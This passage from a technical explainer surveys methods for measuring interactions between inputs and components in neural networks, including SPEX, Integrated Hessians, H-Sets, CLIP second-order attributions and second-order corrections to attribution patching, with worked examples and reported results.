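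Nobody can check these scores exactly on a long prompt. Thies and colleagues computed the true interactions by brute force for up to 25 inputs. For more inputs, they relied on models with a known structure, such as decision trees, or on indirect tests. The models tested have also been fairly small. The largest model of known size used to test SPEX and its successors is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini was also tested, but OpenAI has not published its size.

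### How sparse are the interactions?

SPEX can't determine whether the interactions in long prompts are sparse. It found an average of 82 nonzero coefficients in the longest film reviews, but with 768 bins it could not have found many thousands. Its R² of 0.71 on those reviews leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, which could come from a very large number of small interactions.

Researchers can test short prompts directly by running the model on every masked version. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a model's output on all masked versions of a multiple-choice question. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that there are usually 50 to 150 such interactions per prompt in models of up to about 14 billion parameters. *Reconciling Contradictory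 Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that only a small fraction of interactions were large.

These results support the assumption, with two reservations. First, a small percentage can still be a lot of interactions. By the first study's count, a 13-word question has 16,384 interactions, and 3% of them is about 490. Second, the studies choose a description that makes the list short. They allow "or" interactions, which apply if at least one of several words is present, as well as the usual "and" interactions. A single "or" over ten words would take 1,023 "and" interactions to express.

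A short list is also less useful if it changes for no good reason. The prompt-sensitivity study made trivial changes to the template around a question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. The model's answer did change for one question about which animal does not lay eggs. There, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. This is worrying for studies of gates because "NOT" is the word in the question that most resembles one.

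Larger interactions were generally less stable than small ones. When Lou and colleagues compared models on the same prompt, they also found that the interactions two models shared tended to involve fewer words and mostly favoured the predicted word. Interactions found in only one model were more numerous, but their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. An interaction between two or three words that recurs across templates and models is therefore much safer to interpret than a large one found once.

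### Half-empty prompts

SPEX and ProxySPEX remove each word with a probability of one half, so a random mask of a 500-word prompt nearly always keeps between 43% and 57% of the words. The faithfulness tests use the same kind of mask. A good score therefore shows that the explanation works on prompts missing about half their words, but people usually want to understand the model's response to the complete prompt.

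The difference matters if the strength of interactions depends on how much of the context is present. Deng, Ren and colleagues found that it does in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). For each pair of inputs, they averaged the four-term interaction over contexts with exactly m of the other inputs present. They call m the order of the interaction, although the interaction is always between two inputs. The average strength was high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other inputs were present, and lowest when about half were. This held for image classifiers, 3D-shape models, small networks for tabular data and four BERT-type language models. Nobody has reported the same measurement for a current large language model.

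Deng and colleagues explain the dip by the number of possible contexts. There is only one empty context and one full one, but there are an enormous number of half-full ones, which pull the network's weights in different directions during training. Under their assumptions, the learning signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of contexts. With 100 inputs, this would make mid-range interactions more than 10¹⁴ times weaker than those in an empty context. The observed dip is far milder, so they fitted the curve with a much smaller effective number of inputs. Adding a training loss that rewarded mid-range interactions made them stronger, so the dip isn't a hard limit.

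The measure may also exaggerate the dip, because Deng and colleagues average an interaction over contexts before taking the absolute value. If a third input flips the interaction's sign, the positive and negative values can cancel, as they can in the Shapley interaction index. The pair would then look weak in mid-sized contexts even if it interacted strongly in each of them.

Still, random masks mostly keep numbers of inputs at which the average pair interaction is weakest. ProxySHAP partly avoids this by choosing how many inputs to keep uniformly at random, so about a tenth of its masks keep more than 90% of the inputs.

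### A gate set by many words

Sparsity is especially doubtful for gates that respond to the language or tone of a whole passage. Suppose 500 words each add 0.001 to a gate, for a total of 0.5, and the gate multiplies a signal of 4 that comes from one other word. The output of 2 is then the sum of 500 equal pair interactions of 0.004 each.

Random masks hide this gate almost completely. About half of the 500 words remain in any mask, so the gate is always close to 0.25 and the signal word appears to add about 1 each time. An explanation with only this effect has an R² of 0.996 on random masks, but it leaves out the gate and understates the signal word's effect on the full prompt, which is 2 rather than 1.

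Interactions are easier to find when the inputs are larger units, such as sentences. If the 500 words form ten equal sentences, each sentence adds 0.05 to the gate and has an interaction of 0.2 with the signal word. The gate now varies more from mask to mask, and the R² of the one-effect explanation drops to 0.83, which leaves some variance that a search can explain with interactions. But we no longer know which words in a sentence matter.

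Long products are hard to find for a different reason. If ten gates, each set by a different word, scale a signal from an eleventh word, a random mask keeps all eleven words once in 2,048 runs on average, or about 21 times in the 43,008 runs SPEX would use. The product is a single term in the Möbius transform, but it has 2,048 equally small Fourier coefficients, many of them for sets of words too large to decode.

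### From words to attention heads

An interaction between words could come from an attention weight, a SwiGLU gate or a nonlinearity near the output, and identifying the interaction correctly doesn't show which. Lou and colleagues found many of the same interactions in models with different architectures, which suggests that different mechanisms can produce them. Butler and colleagues describe ProxySPEX as a precursor to mechanistic work, since it identifies which combinations of inputs matter but not how the model uses them.

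The same search can treat components of the model as inputs. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They set the outputs of a random subset of heads to zero 5,000 times, each time recording the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor. They used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to remove. On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned using the lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices.

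Interactions aren't always needed for this kind of task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a first-order search for the five heads that matter most for arithmetic word problems in the same model. With 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, the search did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. Those 500 runs were a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues had used, so the comparison gives little evidence of how ProxySPEX performs with the full number of runs. The result still adds to the evidence that single scores work as a filter.

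Butler and colleagues also found that heads in the first three layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions were much stronger in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they can't gate one another. Their interaction must arise further on, for example in a later layer or when the model's logits become a right or wrong answer.

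The experiment itself may account for part of the interactions' strength within a layer. When Butler and colleagues removed some of a layer's heads, they scaled up the outputs of the rest to compensate, so removing one head changed the contribution of every other head in its layer. They did this at every depth, so the scaling can't easily explain why the interactions grow stronger in later layers.

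## What does the Hessian show, and when does it show nothing?

Shapley interaction indices and searches such as SPEX measure interactions by removing inputs and running the model again. Second derivatives measure interactions without removing any inputs. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a model's output, with one row and one column per input. Its off-diagonal entries are the mixed derivatives.

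For the product g·s of a gate and a signal, the mixed derivative (the rate at which the slope with respect to s changes with g) is 1 for all values of g and s. It therefore detects the gate even when it is shut, which most first-order scores miss. It is still 1 when the gate and signal are both zero and the plain gradient vanishes.

The mixed derivative also works for two instruments that agree. With reliabilities r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1, the slope of the estimate along the first measurement is its weight, r₁/(r₁ + r₂) = 0.8. Differentiating this weight with respect to r₁ gives

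∂²(estimate)/∂r₁∂x₁ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂)² = 1/25 = 0.04

This expression doesn't contain the measurements, so its value is 0.04 whether the instruments read 10 and 10 or 10 and 5. It also doesn't cancel over a dataset in which each instrument reads higher than the other equally often, as the slope along r₁ does.

The size of an entry depends on the units. For the first measurement and the second reliability, the entry is −r₁/(r₁ + r₂)² = −0.16, four times the size of the entry for the first measurement and the first reliability. This is because r₂ is only 1 while r₁ is 4, so a one-unit change is proportionally larger for r₂. A 1% rise in either reliability shifts the first measurement's weight by about 0.0016.

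A nonzero Hessian entry for two different inputs shows that their effects aren't additive, which can happen without a gate. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining Explanations* that in a film-review classifier, several negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively, because each one matters less when the others are present. The Hessian is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two inputs is the gate.

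### Gates that are firmly shut

The mixed derivative is 1 only when we differentiate with respect to the gate and the signal. If we replace the gate with the quantity that sets it, the derivative is multiplied by the slope of the gate's nonlinearity. In a SwiGLU layer the gate is Swish(z), so the Hessian entry for the projection z and the signal is the slope of Swish at z. This slope is 0.84 for the half-open gate (z = 0.74). The gate is shut at both z = 0 and z = −10, but the slope is 0.5 at z = 0 and about −0.0004 at z = −10. The Hessian therefore shows a shut gate that a small increase in z would open, but does not show one that needs a large increase.

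The mixed derivative also shrinks in attention as a head's weight on a token approaches 1. If the weight is A, the mixed derivative of the head's output with respect to that token's attention score and its value is A(1 − A). This is 0.16 for a weight of 0.8 and about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99, although redirecting the head to other tokens would change its output more in the second case.

Janizek and colleagues trained a small network on XOR, where the output is high if exactly one of two inputs is on. The whole network is saturated, so its output is flat around all four input combinations and the Hessian is zero there, even though switching on the second input reverses the effect of the first.

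### Integrated gradients applied twice

Their solution, Integrated Hessians, averages second derivatives between a baseline and the input. The integrated-gradients score of input i, φᵢ, is itself a function of all the inputs, so integrated gradients can explain it in turn. The score Γᵢⱼ is what the method attributes to input j when φᵢ is the output to explain. For two different inputs,

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(b + αβ(x − b))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

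The α comes from the chain rule, because moving xⱼ moves a point on the inner path by only α times as much. The β appears because xᵢ has covered only a fraction β of its distance from the baseline at each point on the outer path. The diagonal score Γᵢᵢ has the same form plus a first-order term, (xᵢ − bᵢ)·∫∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ. All the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).

In the running example (g = 0.5, s = 4, zero baseline), the first application gives the gate a score of g·s/2. The second application splits this score equally, so g·s/4 = 0.5 goes to the gate and 0.5 to the signal. The signal's score splits in the same way, so each of the four cells of the matrix contains 0.5, and they sum to the output of 2. The sum 2g + s/4 has the same Shapley values as the product, but its diagonal cells are both 1 and its off-diagonal cells are 0, so Integrated Hessians can distinguish a product from a sum.

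However, the method, unlike the plain Hessian, cannot detect a shut gate from a zero baseline. The factor (g − 0) is zero when the gate is shut, so every cell is zero. With an open-gate baseline (g = 1, s = 0), the interaction appears as −0.5 in each off-diagonal cell.

On XOR, Integrated Hessians correctly gives a negative interaction when both inputs are on. Janizek and colleagues also trained networks on sums of 20 pairwise interactions among 10 inputs, using products, maxima, minima and two other functions. They removed the interactions in order of estimated strength, retrained the network, and measured how quickly its error grew. Integrated Hessians did better than the plain Hessian. On one of the functions, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), only a sampled Shapley interaction index did about as well, but it took much longer to compute.

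They also used the method to compare two language classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

### Leakage onto the diagonal

The diagonal cells of the running example misleadingly suggest that the gate and the signal each contribute 0.5 alone, when neither has any effect without the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call a function a pure interaction if it depends on every input in a set and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. With a zero baseline, g·s is a pure interaction of the gate and the signal. Integrated Hessians fails their baseline test, which requires a method to assign a pure interaction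 to its own set of inputs and nothing to smaller sets.

The leak can be much larger than half. The function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ is also a pure interaction, but by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula, x₁ alone gets (100/101)², or 98%, and the pair gets about 2%. Leakage also occurred in Baniecki and colleagues' small trained arithmetic transformer, where Integrated Hessians assigned an individual effect to the minus sign, although a minus sign should have none until a number follows it.

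The diagonal is correct as a measure of how much the gate's integrated-gradients score, g·s/2, depends on the gate itself. But Janizek and colleagues also describe the diagonal as an input's main effect after subtracting its interactions, and that description is wrong for a product.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two remedies. One calculates the effects of single inputs and pairs directly from the Möbius transform, subtracts them from the model, and applies Integrated Hessians to the remainder. The other, sum of powers, treats single inputs and pairs the same way but divides products of three or more inputs among pairs only, in proportion to the sum of each pair's exponents. For x₁²x₂x₃ with all inputs equal to 1, each pair containing x₁ gets 3/8, and the pair of x₂ and x₃ gets 1/4. The Shapley–Taylor index ignores the exponents and gives each pair 1/3.

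| Method and baseline | Gate alone | Signal alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either remedy, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians, (1, 0) | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Either remedy, (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Sum of powers passes the baseline test and, like the Shapley–Taylor index, satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. It also satisfies a continuity condition, which requires the scores of a function's Taylor approximations to approach the scores of the function. If a method is linear and continuous, its behaviour on products of powers determines its behaviour on every function with a convergent Taylor series, including networks built from sigmoids, Swish and softmax. Sum of powers is therefore the only linear and continuous method that divides products as it does. The division rule is still a choice, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn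 doubt that any single method is best.

For a simple gate, the remedies add little, because the pair score of 2 is just the four-term interaction, which takes four evaluations of the function and no derivatives. With more inputs, sum of powers has to average over subsets of the other inputs, as the Shapley value does, so it takes much more computation than Integrated Hessians. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test either remedy on a trained network.

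### Why ReLU networks have no curvature

A network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks between pieces, where they are undefined. Such a network can still approximate a product, because g·s = [(g + s)² − (g − s)²]/4 and ReLU units can approximate a square with straight segments.

Suppose the segments meet the true square at every whole number. At g = 0.5 and s = 4, the network's output of 2 is exactly right, and so are its slopes of 4 along the gate and 0.5 along the signal. But as the gate moves from 0 to 1, the slope along the signal stays at 0.5, then jumps to 1.5 when the gate passes 1. The whole interaction is in these jumps, and the Hessian is zero on both sides of each one. The same would be true of a network like Orhan and Ma's, which learned to weight cues by reliability with a layer of ReLU units.

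Current language models mostly avoid a zero Hessian because they contain explicit products and smooth nonlinearities. But if a ReLU sets the gate and the gate's projection is negative, the product adds nothing to the Hessian, because both the gate and its slope are zero.

Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation, softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

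Replacing ReLU with softplus requires no retraining, and a larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU. A proof cited in support of this substitution shows that it barely changes the outputs and the first-order attributions. The proof doesn't cover second derivatives, which depend heavily on β. One unit from ReLU's kink, the second derivative of softplus is 0.2 for β = 1 and 0.0005 for β = 10. A single entry of the smoothed Hessian therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of β.

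Integrating along a path reduces this dependence, because the area under the second derivative is always 1, the size of the jump in slope. But a larger β makes the curve narrower, so estimating the integral takes more sample points. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points that grows with β², so going from β = 1 to β = 10 raises the bound a hundredfold. A small β makes the integral easier to compute but changes the network more. At the kink, softplus exceeds ReLU by 0.07 for β = 10 and by 0.69 for β = 1.

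### The cost of every pair

A model with d inputs has a Hessian with d² entries, about half of them duplicates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the Hessian has about 23 billion entries and takes up 91 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Software usually computes the matrix one column at a time, which takes 150,528 extra backward passes.

Text is more manageable if we only need a total for each pair of tokens, because that takes only one extra pass per token. Integrated Hessians repeats the calculation at every point on its path. Janizek and colleagues usually needed around 50 points and never more than 300, which means 50,000 to 300,000 passes for a 1,000-token prompt. SPEX takes about 43,000 runs for a prompt of that length, and each run takes less compute because it needs no derivatives.

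Hessians are also hard to compute in practice because the fast "fused" implementations of attention don't support a second backward pass. *The Standardization Trap* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, computed its Hessians with a slower version of attention and had to check them against changes in the fast version's gradient. The overhead is much smaller for methods that use second derivatives only to improve the scores of single tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports a runtime about 1.4 times that of first-order methods, and a low-rank approximation cut that by nearly 27% with a slight loss of quality.

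### Growing sets of pixels

Computing only a few rows of the Hessian reduces the amount of computation. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers in *H-Sets*. They divide the image into regions with a segmentation model and start a set from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score in a region. They compute that pixel's row of the Hessian and add every pixel whose entry exceeds 0.5. They repeat this from the added pixels until the set has 2,000 members for ImageNet photographs, or 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Each image gets five such sets.

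Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian only to select pixels. Because the Hessian vanishes where the network is saturated, they score the finished pixel sets with first-order gradients averaged along a path. They also found that softplus produced noisy interactions, so they used a different smooth approximation to ReLU.

The test of the method used four classifiers and 1,000 correctly classified images. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels with values interpolated from their surroundings and measures how much accuracy falls, so a larger drop is better. MoXI, the strongest of the other interaction methods on most of the models, scores image patches with Shapley interactions.

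| Model | ImageNet: integrated gradients | MoXI | H-Sets | CUB: integrated gradients | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets had the best result on every model, but usually by a small margin. It took 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients.

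It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the Hessian. The MobileNet result stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but we would see the same thing if the exact Hessian values hardly mattered. The first-order choice of starting pixel clearly matters, since the VGG result on CUB fell from 0.65 to 0.50 with random starting pixels. Filling the same regions with randomly chosen pixels would test the Hessian's contribution more directly.

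The design also limits what we can learn about gates from the sets. The search applies its threshold to the signed entry, so it ignores pairs in which one pixel weakens the effect of another. A set can also grow as a chain, in which the first pixel interacts with the second and the second with the third, even if all three have no joint effect.

### Matching captions to images

CLIP has a structure that makes second derivatives much cheaper. It encodes an image a and a caption b separately, as vectors u(a) and v(b), and scores the match by their dot product, Σₖ uₖ(a)·vₖ(b). Every term is an image quantity times a text quantity. Since neither encoder sees the other's input, the mixed derivative for an image input aᵢ and a text input bⱼ splits into first derivatives:

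∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ = Σₖ (∂uₖ/∂aᵢ)·(∂vₖ/∂bⱼ)

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024 preprint, revised 2025) averages each factor along its own path. The image path starts from a black image and the text path from padding tokens. Multiplying the averages together with the distances from these baselines gives a score for every pair of image patch and token without a second backward pass.

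This method's scores add up to the four-term interaction, apart from numerical error, because it moves the image and the caption independently and so covers the whole rectangle between baseline and input. Integrated Hessians moves all the inputs together along one line. If the gate in the running example came from one encoder and the signal from the other, this method would give the pair the full score of 2.

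Moeller and colleagues tested whether the patch with the highest score for a word lies inside the box annotators drew around the object. They used about 3,500 image–caption pairs from the COCO dataset and attributed to the encoders' second-to-last layer. For OpenAI's CLIP model, the patch was inside the box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best of the four other methods. On Flickr30k, the figures were 72.1% and 51.4%.

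A miss can come from the model or from the attribution method. For a CLIP model trained on the LAION dataset, accuracy on COCO rose from 63.3% to 83.2% after Moeller and colleagues trained the model further on COCO captions. They used the same attribution method both times, so many of the earlier misses probably came from the model.

The signs of the scores are more informative than their locations. In images with two different objects, the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatched object therefore often lowers the similarity CLIP computes between image and caption, which a single score for each patch can't show. As a check, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a wrong one. The score between the new word and the original object's region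 fell in 95.2% of cases, and in 74.1% on a larger set of automatically generated captions.

The method covers only pairs that span the two encoders. If "not" reverses the meaning of a later word inside the text encoder, the scores include the effect without showing which words interacted. The factorisation also fails for models that mix image and text in the same layers. Because the attributions stop at the second-to-last layer, where attention has already mixed information between positions, a high score for a patch may partly reflect other parts of the image.

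## Can second derivatives correct attributions inside a language model?

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation, δ = a′ − a, by the slope of the output f. By Taylor's theorem, the true effect of the patch is

f(a + δ) − f(a) = ∇f·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For small patches, ½δᵀHδ is the main part of its error, because the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

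For the product of a gate g = 0.5 and a signal s = 4, the remainder is zero and ½δᵀHδ is the change in the gate times the change in the signal. The first-order estimate is therefore exact for a patch that changes only the gate. If a patch raises the gate by 0.5 and lowers the signal by 2, the output stays at 1 × 2 = 2, but the first-order estimate of the change is 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = +1. Adding the cross term, 0.5 × (−2) = −1, gives the correct change of zero.

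Joint changes like this are normal in gated layers, where the gate and the signal come from the same vector. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input x = 3 is multiplied separately by 4 and by 5, and the two results are multiplied to give 180. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 180, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 360. The output is 20x², so its second derivative is 40, and subtracting the correction of ½ × 40 × 3² = 180 from the predicted fall makes the estimate exact.

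Edin and colleagues instead halve the gradient, as in the half rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Halving also gives 180, but only because this patch removes x completely. If x falls from 3 to 2, the output falls by 100. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 120, halving predicts 60, and the second-order estimate is again exact.

### Hessian-vector products

The correction is a single number, so computing it does not require the whole Hessian. Zhang and Wang (2026) use a Hessian-vector product in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result to get Hδ. A second dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ. The calculation takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

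A second-order correction isn't enough if the curvature changes a lot between the original and patched values. Suppose a patch shuts a Swish gate by moving its projection from 0.74 to −10, while the signal stays at 4. The output falls by 2. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 36, because it extends the slope at 0.74 to −10. Adding the second-order term changes the prediction to a rise of 52, which is even further off.

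Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each:

estimate = Σₖ [∇f(aₖ)·δ/K + ½(δ/K)ᵀH(aₖ)(δ/K)], with aₖ = a + (k/K)δ for k = 0, …, K − 1

Five steps give a fall of 1.5 for the Swish gate. In general, the bound on the error shrinks as 1/K².

They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. It is 0 if only the gate changes, 1 for the joint change above, and 2.4 for the Swish gate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so anyone who has the score can apply a one-step correction without computing another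 one. The score is more useful for deciding which components need several steps or an exact patch.

### Accuracy in models of up to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. The tasks are indirect object identification (the name task), choosing a year later than one in the prompt, and completing a factual statement.

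| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
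| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction removed more than four fifths of the error. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, as in the Swish example, and five steps brought it slightly below its original level. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a single Taylor expansion.

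The correction did little on the factual tasks. Those prompts replace a word with a random token, but so do the year prompts, on which the correction worked well in Llama. Finer steps don't seem to help either. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Unless the output changes very abruptly along the path, curvature probably doesn't cause most of the remaining error there. The error could come from limited numerical precision, or from a difference between the patch being estimated and the patch used to measure the true effect.

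The one-step correction can raise the rank of an important head that attribution patching underestimates. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 had a true effect of 0.77 on the name task, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. But across all 144 heads, the rank correlation with the true effects stayed at 0.57.

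### Downstream or local curvature?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises downstream, in the network's response to the patch, rather than in the nonlinearity of the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network along a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%.

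This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and φ(z) its activation, the chain rule gives

d²f/dz² = (d²f/dφ²)·φ′(z)² + (df/dφ)·φ″(z)

The first term is downstream curvature. The second is local curvature, φ″(z), times the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. Zhang and Wang compare the sum of the two terms with φ″(z) alone. Since the slope varies in size and sign between neurons, the correlation could be near zero even if the second term dominated.

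Their other results suggest that it often does. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4% when they patched them after it. Both patches pass through the same downstream network, so most of the 35% must involve the activation function. Downstream curvature is a more convincing explanation for larger components, such as whole feed-forward layers, whose outputs feed both the gates and the signals of every later SwiGLU layer. When they patched these outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 46%, and the one-step correction reduced it to 16%.

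### The cost of a correction

Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten steps would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models. But exact activation patching takes only one forward pass per head, so computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each head is slower than the patching it approximates.

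The correction saves time only if one product serves many heads. Zhang and Wang describe how to do this by multiplying the Hessian by the changes in all the heads at once and reading off each head's part. Head i's part is then

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other heads j

which includes its interactions with every other head. If the gate rises by 0.5 and the signal falls by 2, this shortcut splits the cross term of −1 equally between them. The gate's estimate changes from 2, which is exact for a patch of the gate alone, to 1.5. The signal's changes from −1 to −1.5. The two add up to zero, the correct joint effect, but neither is the effect of a single patch. Zhang and Wang count costs per head in their tables, which suggests that the accuracy figures above come from separate products.

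The cross terms are large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared them with each head's own curvature on the name task in Qwen3-8B. For a typical head, the square root of the cross terms' summed squares was 5.8 times the head's own curvature when the calculation included 32 heads, and 77 times when it included all 1,152.

They also timed the methods on the feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons in four or five steps took 131 to 170 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons took 53 to 125 seconds. Exact patching was faster partly because many patches can run in a single batch. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches.

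### Learning from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore use exact patches to correct the rest of the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches 64 neurons per layer, chosen to cover both large and small estimates, and adds the median error to the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. It replaces the largest remaining estimates with another 192 exact patches.

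Compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error on Gemma-2-9B and 14% to 18% less on Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The absolute gains are small because attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons. In one comparison on the name task, attribution patching's total error was 1.5% of the total effect. Checking the largest estimates reduced this to 1.3%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 1.0%.

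A second version learns each attention head's typical error from 50 earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, it reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Errors on factual tasks may therefore be regular enough to learn even where curvature doesn't explain them, although the two papers used different models and measures. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because it had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large. Neither version identifies the products that cause the errors.

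### Earlier fixes and their targets

Two earlier methods change how attribution patching handles particular operations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed AtP\* to produce a shortlist of important components to check by exact patching. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch one by one. One extra run can rule out an unimportant component on the shortlist, but an important component left off the list goes undetected. AtP\* addresses two causes of such omissions.

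One is saturated attention. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.99 to a token with value 4 and 0.01 to a token with value 0, and a patch to the query makes the two weights equal. The output falls by 1.96. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.18, because the weights hardly respond to small changes in the query. A one-step Hessian correction predicts 0.59. AtP\* predicts 1.96 because it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network. A local correction can therefore be more accurate than a Hessian of the whole network if the main nonlinearity is local and the patch is large.

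The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can make the total look negligible. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. The average has no sign, so it is useful for ranking components but doesn't estimate their effects. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues measured how many runs it took to find the most important components, not how accurate the estimates were.

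Edin and colleagues instead target the effect of changing several components together. Their method, GIM, addresses cases where a head splits its attention between tokens that carry the same information. Suppose a head has attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, which give weights of about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores barely changes the output, because the weight moves to the other token with the same value. Suppressing both reduces the output from about 1 to 0. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair and found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

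In the backward pass, GIM doubles the softmax temperature, which changes the weights to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The third token now has enough weight to give the first two scores a noticeable slope. GIM also holds the scale factors of normalisation layers constant and halves the gradient at every product.

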